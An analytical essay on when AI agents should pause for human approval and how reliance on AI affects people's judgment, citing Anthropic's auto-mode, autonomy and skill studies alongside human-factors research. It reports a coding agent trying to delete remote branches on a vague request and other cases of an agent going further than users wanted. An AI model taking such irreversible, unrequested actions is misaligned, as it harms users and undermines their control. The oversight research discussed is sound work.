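An agent that checks with a bakery owner before signing a lease has stopped at a decision point. Most of its steps, such as adding up columns or comparing rents, don't require her input, so it needs a way to tell which ones do. It can look for any of three signs: her wishes are unclear, the step is hard to undo, or she has to answer for the result.

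Unclear wishes and irreversible steps matter little when the stakes are low. If the agent doesn't know which colours its user likes in a chart, it can pick some and let her change them. It can also delete a duplicate spreadsheet without asking, even though the deletion is permanent. But her having to answer for the result can be reason enough to stop, even when her wishes are clear and the step is reversible. Suppose the agent is about to tell the head baker that his shift will start at four. It may be sure that she wants this, and she could reverse it tomorrow, but he works for her and will expect her to have known about the message.

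Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case with all three signs. A user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. The request was vague, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The deletion would have been permanent, and the user would have had to explain the loss to anyone else who used the branches.

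### Approving a step without controlling it

A system can stop to ask a person without putting them in control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they intended to cover civilian systems such as self-driving cars as well.

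- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: people can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be "in the loop" without having control. The person may influence a process but not the part that matters most morally, or may know too little to use their influence. They give the example of someone whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Naming that person as responsible doesn't help, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming someone who lacked them would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

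The owner whose agent accepted a ten-year lease under a plan she had approved was in much the same position. The agent ignored her reasons for wanting a shorter lease, so tracking failed, and the decision traces back to her only formally.

The number of approvals a person gives is a poor measure of her control, because she can have control without approving anything. Suppose she tells an agent to decline any lease longer than five years, knowing she may miss out on a good unit. When the agent declines such a lease overnight, it is acting on her reasons, and she can explain the refusal to anyone who asks.

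For the bakery, though, the tracing condition is too weak, because decisions that are the owner's to make should be traceable to her. The condition requires only at least one responsible human, who could be the agent's developer. That would help a court decide whom to blame, but the owner would still be running a kind of shop she hadn't chosen.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

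An agent is rarely certain that the person wants it to take a particular step. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper that several of Microsoft's later guidelines draw on, gives a rule for deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz illustrated it with LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

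The rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then

expected utility of acting = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)

The program calculates the value of asking and of doing nothing in the same way.

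Suppose the agent could pay a deposit to hold the empty unit for the bakery owner. If she wants this, paying is worth 10. If she doesn't, she loses the money, which costs 40. Asking her costs 2 because it interrupts her, and doing nothing scores 0. If the agent asks and she says yes, it pays the deposit and the result is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If she says no, the only loss is the 2. The three options are then worth

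- acting: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40
- asking: 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2
- doing nothing: 0

The agent should do nothing when p is below 20 per cent, ask when it is between 20 and 95 per cent, and act when it is above 95 per cent. Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p − 2 is above 0, and acting is better than asking when 50p − 40 is above 10p − 2.

| Chance that she wants it | Acting | Asking | Doing nothing | Best choice |
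|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −35 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −15 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 5 | 7 | 0 | Ask |
| 97% | 8.5 | 7.7 | 0 | Act |

If the agent could not ask, it should act whenever p was above 80 per cent. Being able to ask raises that threshold to 95 per cent because asking costs much less than making a wrong payment. As long as asking is worthwhile for some values of p, the upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an unwanted action. If a wrong payment cost 400 instead of 40, the agent would need to be 99.5 per cent sure before paying without asking.

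If the owner is serving a queue of customers and asking costs 8, asking is no longer the best choice at any probability. The agent should then pay if the probability is above 80 per cent and do nothing if it is below. Oddly, this means the agent takes more risks with the owner's money when she is busy. It could usually wait to ask until the queue has gone. Horvitz allowed for this by having LookOut delay its offers of help, because users needed more time to read long messages before they were ready for it.

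Horvitz also suggested doing less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. An agent can similarly draft the letter to the landlord and leave it unsent.

The rule improves on the Empower algorithm, which stops where the next words are hard to predict, regardless of how much depends on them. But someone has to supply the values the rule uses. This is easy enough for a calendar, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds of the user's time, and LookOut let users adjust the values or set the thresholds directly. It is much harder to say how much worse an unwanted ten-year lease is than being asked a question.

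A more basic problem is that the rule treats a question only as a way to find out what the person wants. With the values above, an agent that is 97 per cent sure the owner would accept the lease should, under the rule, sign without asking her. But she would have to answer for that lease, and predicting that she would agree is not the same as getting her agreement. Designers can raise the penalty for an unwanted lease until the agent always asks, but then they have already decided that the choice is hers. Expected utility therefore suits the first two signs of a decision point better than the third.

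### Approval fatigue

The calculation also assumes that the person thinks before answering. People who answer dozens of prompts a day may stop thinking about them, which Anthropic's engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most prompts are probably for harmless commands.

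The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated check in auto mode caught 89 per cent. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check had allowed. People caught about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

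Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a bad command could not have cost them anything. People whose own files were at risk would probably look harder. But that doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. (Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, which could account for some of it.)

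These results change the calculation in the deposit example. Suppose the owner approves every payment she wants but catches only 13.6 per cent of those she doesn't. Asking is then never the best choice, whatever the probability, because it takes her attention and prevents few unwanted payments. She would need to catch more than a quarter of them for asking ever to be the best choice.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical. But it suggests that the result also applies to people who have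 something to lose.

Anthropic's engineers tested an earlier version of the automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses they examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's shared history. The check is good at detecting danger but less good at determining what the person agreed to, which decision points are meant to establish.

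Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but 3 per cent of its permission prompts. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a change to a draft, so the gap doesn't just reflect how much attention users pay. Still, people clearly have more to say about a plan than about whether to run the next command.

### From approving each step to watching

Experienced users are more likely than new users to let the agent run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, at a time when the product asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced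 users interrupted in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a person's message and the agent's next stop.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving actions one by one to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions could come from the design, since users who have switched off approval prompts can't refuse a bad action at the prompt and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. They didn't interrupt in the other 91 per cent of turns, and we can't tell from the data whether they were watching.

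Anthropic uses these findings to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action. It says such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the focus should be on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its experiment with the testers supports the part about approvals.

The second half depends on the work. Programmers can test code before they release it and often restore an earlier version if it fails, so they can intervene late. The bakery owner can't take back an email that has already reached the landlord. Such steps are uncommon, at least in present use. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of its agents' actions through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 250 actions in an afternoon would need to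 stop about twice. The estimate comes from a model's reading of single actions, nearly half of them in software engineering, so an agent that mostly writes to landlords and suppliers would probably have to stop more often.

The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses may matter most where people are least involved. In data from Anthropic's developer interface, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

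| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Why people interrupted it | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
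| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches, which is the reason closest to a real decision point. But people most often interrupted to provide context or correct something, so Claude evidently failed to ask at some points when it should have. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also sorted the reasons into these groups.

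### When questions make people less careful

Sturgeon and colleagues count clarifying questions as support for a person's agency, and they found that newer models asked more such questions. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that these questions can also make people less wary.

In the experiment, 180 people each worked through three everyday choices, such as finding a flat or buying earbuds. Half answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. Each person received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

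People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They spent less time reviewing the recommendation (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52 per cent against 39). The increase was concentrated in faults on topics the assistant had asked about, which people accepted 60 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for other faults.

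Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The recommendations fit these people's preferences better, and these people also accepted more of the sound ones (76 per cent against 61). But a recommendation can fit someone's preferences and still fail to meet a requirement. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a topic as settled once the assistant has asked about it, or that a personalised answer may look more carefully considered than it is. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also used prepared answers and choices with no real consequences, so people spending their own money might check more.

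Suppose an agent asks the bakery owner whether she prefers a unit on the high street or one near the school. She says the high street, and the agent finds her one there, but with a ten-year lease, which she had ruled out in her first message. These results suggest that the question about location makes her more likely to miss the problem with the lease. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the system show which requirements it has checked and check its own answer more carefully on the topics it asked about. It could also ask people to compare the result with their requirements. The agent could show the owner her five-year limit next to the ten-year lease and ask about the difference.

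### Letting the person set the timing

The person can also decide in advance when the system should step in. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved Rush Hour puzzles, sliding cars around a crowded grid to let a red one out. One group had no help, and another could press a button to have the AI make a few moves. People in the third group set a timer before each puzzle, so that the AI made a chosen number of moves whenever they had been idle for, say, ten seconds. Each puzzle had a three-dollar budget, which fell by one cent per second and five cents per AI move.

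The two groups with help performed about equally well, and neither made significantly more progress than the people without it. The timer group rated the AI as more helpful than the button group did, with averages of 5.0 and 4.1 out of 7. That difference was statistically significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. One participant in the timer group said the help felt like "a gentle nudge", while another would have preferred a button. Several people in the button group wanted the AI to step in when they were stuck, as it did for the timer group.

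With 22 people in each group, this is slim evidence. The AI was also a search algorithm that always had the shortest solution, so it never had to work out what anyone wanted. But one idea carries over to agents. People can hand over the timing without giving up control, because they set the rule themselves. An agent's owner might tell it to draft a reply if she hasn't answered the landlord within two days. The draft would be welcome, but sending it automatically could take the decision away from her, since silence can mean that she is still thinking.

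### How many decision points, and at what level

Office workers say they want to keep control of important decisions. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction in the Workplace* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports that 95 per cent of respondents wanted a human to confirm before an agent takes a critical business decision. It also reports that 86 per cent wanted to be able to intervene, override or disengage the agent, and 85 per cent wanted it to act like a teammate that asks for approval or clarification at key moments.

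These percentages need some care because all three researchers work at SAP, a large business software company, and the survey covered only 22 people at a workshop, most in technical roles. The 95 per cent is therefore about 21 people, and the researchers acknowledge that participants had selected themselves. The 12 interviews that followed are more informative because people explained what they meant by "critical". They mentioned spending above a set limit, effects on business results, long-term commitments such as choosing a supplier, and anything that affects employees. They wanted to start and guide the work without managing every step.

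In *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026), 107 people compared mock-up screens of an agent that plans how to load trucks. Showing the agent's reasoning, next steps and data sources made people 38 percentage points more likely to choose a screen. A warning on recommendations the agent was unsure about added 22 points, but a button to stop or pause the agent added only 5, which could be due to chance. A stop button has little appeal in a mock-up where nothing goes wrong, so this result is no reason to leave it out. The results suggest that people want to understand what the agent is doing before they use their power to stop it. The experiment did not test asking people to confirm critical decisions, and it measured which screens people liked, not how well they supervised the agent.

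People can want to confirm critical decisions and still approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, because few prompts involve anything as critical as a supplier contract or someone's job. People seem to make the same distinction when they work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change. A model judged who had made each decision, and programming may divide more neatly than other work, but the same division is sensible for the bakery.

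An agent should therefore have few decision points, and they should concern aims and commitments rather than single commands. Their number should depend on how many commitments the work involves, not on how many actions the agent takes. For the second shop, the agent might stop five times, first to agree on the plan and then before it applies for the loan, offers terms to a landlord, accepts a lease or tells the staff about new hours. An automated check can look for dangerous commands between stops, and the owner can read a log of the routine work if she wants. No study has yet compared this arrangement with one that has many more stops, so the right number is partly guesswork.

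Approving the plan can't replace the later stops, because a line that looks harmless in the plan can turn into a ten-year commitment. The wording of each stop also matters. "Send this email?" is easy to approve without much thought, whereas "This reply commits you to the unit for ten years, and you said five at most" shows her the decision she is making. She should also be able to change the list of stops along the way. If she notices she is approving things without reading them, she could remove some of the smaller stops and keep the ones for the lease and the loan.

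## Sharing the thinking or handing it over

An agent might stop before accepting a lease and tell the bakery owner plainly what it would commit her to, but she still has to judge whether the forecast behind the deal makes sense. She probably can if she worked through the forecast with the agent, but if she only read its conclusion, she has the final say on something she can't assess. Shared thinking should prevent this, but it can't mean that she does every sum herself. People have always used things outside their heads to help them think, and it is hard to say which kinds of help leave a person still doing the thinking.

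### Notebooks, charts and minds

Distributed cognition is the view that a group of people and their equipment can do thinking that none of them does alone. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins set it out in his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*, which studied how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down and another plotted them on a chart. Similarly, a bakery's order book, its till records and the head baker's memory of who tends to cancel all affect how many loaves he bakes on a Saturday.

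*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that the extended mind thesis is about one person instead of a group. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that something outside a person's head can be part of their mind. Their example is Otto, who has dementia and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers the address. According to *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's memory does for her, so it is part of his mind. *Situated Psychology* quotes the general rule they rely on, which is that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

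*Enacting Media* counts a notebook as part of its owner's mind only if it is reliable, trustworthy and accessible. An assistant on someone's phone could meet all three conditions, but its owner may never have learned what it tells her, whereas Otto once learned the address he wrote in his notebook. Someone who never doubts a notebook or an assistant also won't notice when it is wrong. So even if the assistant counts as part of her mind, she may not be thinking well with it.

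### Offloading and surrender

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce mental work while still judging the result. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), the source of the second term, gives calculators and satellite navigation as examples of offloading. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which discusses software, gives a spell-checker as another. It also warns that even deliberate surrender can cause a team to gradually understand less of its own program without anyone noticing.

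A person can offload or surrender with the same tool on the same task. Suppose the agent tells the owner that the new shop must sell 260 loaves a day to break even. She might compare this with the 300 a day that her present shop sells after nine years in business, and ask how the agent got the figure. Or she might copy it straight into the loan application. If the figure is right, readers of the application couldn't tell which she did.

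One practical test is to ask whether the person could notice a wrong answer, explain the right one and carry on without the system.

| What the agent did for her | Notice a wrong answer? | Explain the right one? | Carry on without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the spelling in a letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calculated the loan repayments | Only if it is far off | In outline | Yes, with the bank's calculator |
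| Built a forecast whose assumptions she worked through | Often | Yes | Roughly, with fewer scenarios |
| Built a forecast of which she read only the recommendation | No | No | No |
| Explained the break clause in the lease | Probably not | Partly | Only with a solicitor |

Many people couldn't carry on alone, and this is often harmless. Few shop owners could work out a loan repayment by hand, for example. It is more serious if the shop owner can't notice a wrong answer, because she wouldn't know when to get help. A careful person can fail the test too. She hasn't been lazy about the lease clause, but she needs a solicitor to check it.

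The test measures what a person is able to do, so it can miss surrender, which depends on what she actually did. Someone who could easily catch a mistake may not look for it.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example of the same type, a loaf and a roll cost $4.40 together, and the loaf costs $4 more than the roll. Many people say the roll costs 40 cents, but it costs 20.

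In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the others could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

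When they did and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, they gave the wrong answer it suggested in 73.2 per cent of such cases, rejected it and got the puzzle right in 19.7 per cent, and rejected it but made a different mistake in 7.1 per cent.

The table shows how many puzzles people got right in the first and third experiments. Its last two columns include puzzles where people didn't consult the assistant.

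| | No assistant | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender, which probably overstates how much thinking people gave up. More than half the answers from people without an assistant were also wrong, so some who followed it would have made the same mistake without it. Others may have thought about its explanation and found it convincing. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of harm. If anything, it understates the harm to people who consulted the assistant, because the average includes many who didn't.

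People with the assistant were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice became less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy.

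In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy without the assistant from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the assistant was right, and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Rushed people with a reliable assistant could therefore do better than unhurried people working alone, but those with a faulty one got few puzzles right.

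In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. Payment and feedback always came together, so we can't tell which helped. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to.

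These results show that people often don't check, even when a few seconds of arithmetic would expose the mistake. They are weaker evidence of how often this does damage in ordinary use, because an assistant that got half of such simple puzzles wrong would soon lose its users. An assistant that is rarely wrong causes fewer errors, but it also gives people less reason to look for them.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

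Surrender matters more if it leaves people less able to think for themselves afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, and a random group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. The second trial worked the same way. The third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

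| Unaided problems at the end | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the second trial's difference in skipping. The large gap in the first trial is partly suspect because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that check without knowing any fractions. In the second trial, they excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI, and they gave the comparison group a sidebar that also disappeared. The second trial's gap of 6 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the effect on fractions.

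How people used the AI seems to matter. At the end of the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification skipped fewer problems and solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI.

People chose how to use the AI, so asking for hints may not be what protected those who did. The four groups did about equally well on the first short test, which is some evidence that they started with similar ability. But people who had the AI and ignored it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the comparison group, even though both groups had done all the work themselves. Those who ignored the AI were probably more able or more determined in a way the short test missed, and the same could be true of those who wanted only hints.

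*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, has the same weakness. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but the people who asked may have been slower to begin with.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner: after getting answers in seconds, they may feel that ordinary effort takes too long, and they miss the chance to find out what they can do by themselves. Both are plausible, but there may be a simpler explanation, since people lost nothing by skipping and some may just have been annoyed that the AI had gone. The test also came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over months of use.

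In a longer field experiment, published in 2025, Bastani and colleagues let some high-school students practise mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that these students did better than others during practice but worse on a later exam without AI, without realising they had lost ground. Other students used a version that acted as a tutor and didn't simply give them solutions. Maier and colleagues say this design prevented the loss, while Liu and colleagues say it partly reduced it. By either account, students lost less with an assistant that left some of the work to them.

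### Programmers learning something new

Students go to school to learn, but people at work usually want to get a job done and learn along the way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this with 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library, a set of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library as fast as they could. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

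The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The groups differed most on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to debug. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, which could be chance, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

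Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of working.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
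| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Getting the AI to write the code did not by itself prevent learning. The two people with the highest average worked almost exactly like those who had it write everything, except that they then questioned it about the result. They offloaded the typing but still judged the code themselves, which took about four and a half minutes longer than handing over the whole job. The groups are tiny, though, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the table is better for suggesting what to test next than for showing what works.

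The experiment also used a chat assistant, which people had to question and copy from. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write code directly to leave people knowing even less, because people using them don't have to work out what to ask. They have not tested this, but the reasoning applies to the bakery too. An owner who asks a chat assistant 20 questions about a forecast has to think of those questions, but an agent can produce the whole forecast from one request.

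### Designs that make people think first

If people tend not to check the AI's advice, a designer can add a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by asking for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. The main drawback, which their study also revealed, is that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

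Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation in AI conversations, describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Shaw and Nave found that such people were the most likely to surrender, so these designs may be least effective for the people who most need them.

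*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This suggests making answers easier to check, as well as making people stop and think. The agent could put its assumption about sales per square metre next to the figure for the bakery owner's present shop, instead of asking her whether she has considered the forecast carefully. She could then see in seconds whether the forecast assumed railway station sales for a shop on a quiet street.

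Ghosh and colleagues applied forcing questions to the plans that agents present before starting work. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

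Neither asking about assumptions nor asking "what if" questions reduced overreliance significantly compared with asking nothing. Asking about assumptions did better than asking "what if" questions, and the paper's abstract describes it as the most effective way to reduce overreliance. In one analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who identified assumptions judged the output correctly less often than people who answered no questions. The questions made no significant difference to how demanding people found the work. People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, even though they did worse with them, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

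AI systems can also give hints instead of answers. Several companies now offer learning modes that guide people with questions, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and Claude's Learning Mode. Maier and colleagues note that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that people can often get the answer elsewhere. In one creative task they cite, an AI that asked questions instead of supplying ideas preserved the quality of people's ideas and their sense of ownership, but people felt they had to work harder.

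In their own trial, 704 adults in Britain practised fractions with an AI assistant and then took a test without AI. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only if someone explicitly asked for it. Some people also got short feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others got points that rewarded independence. They earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for nothing more than guidance, but only 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

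| | Problems where people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

AI access alone did no significant harm here, unlike in the trials by Liu and colleagues. Maier and colleagues think this is because people had to ask for complete answers, and fewer than 40 per cent of those with the plain assistant ever did. Making people ask is an easy change for a developer, and those who want the complete answer can still get it.

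Feedback reduced requests for full answers and improved test scores, though both effects were only just statistically significant. The points had neither effect, and people who got them asked for less help overall and found the work harder than people who got feedback. Rewarding people for using AI less can evidently discourage useful questions as well as lazy ones.

None of these trials lasted more than about an hour. A person who finds a forcing question mildly irritating on the fifth task may well turn it off by the fiftieth. If she can't, she may start clicking through it, as people do with permission prompts. Designers should probably save such questions for the few decisions where the person's own reasoning matters most.

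### Whether surrender can be sensible

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational, and a calculation from their third experiment supports them. People given payment and feedback, who were more careful than the other participants, turned 37.1 per cent of the wrong answers they saw into right ones, but they also rejected 7.8 per cent of the right answers. If an assistant is right with probability p, checking therefore raises their accuracy by 0.371(1 − p) and lowers it by 0.078p. The two are equal when p is about 0.83. Assuming they checked in the same way whatever the assistant's accuracy, these people would do better by checking its answers when p is below that level and by copying every answer when p is above it.

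The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for decisions like signing a lease. The bakery owner could lose her savings by accepting a bad forecast, while doubting a sound one may take up an evening or mean paying an accountant to look at it. She can also ask the agent to explain its answer, or ask someone else, rather than rely on her own guess. Still, as systems become more accurate, a person needs more skill to improve on them, and someone who always defers to them is unlikely to acquire it.

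The lost skills may not matter, though. Few people regret that they can no longer do long division, and many predicted harm from calculators too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines saved students a lot of time without the decline in retained knowledge that it finds with generative AI. Its explanation is that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out which sum to do, whereas generative AI can do both. This description seems right, but it doesn't show that the lost knowledge is worth keeping.

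Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that basic cognitive abilities are hard to change in either direction. Training on a mental task improves performance on that task but does little for thinking in general, so using AI probably won't make people less intelligent overall. Particular skills are more vulnerable, possibly even in experts. Maier and colleagues mention a study of experienced doctors who, after months of using AI during colonoscopies, found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same months.

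A lost skill matters mainly if the person needs it to judge the AI's work. She doesn't need it if she has another way to find mistakes, or if mistakes do little harm. The bakery owner can compare the agent's repayment figures with the bank's and its bread forecasts with each day's sales, so she risks little by letting her own skill at both tasks fade. She can pay a solicitor to check the break clause in the lease, though the solicitor does need the skill to judge it.

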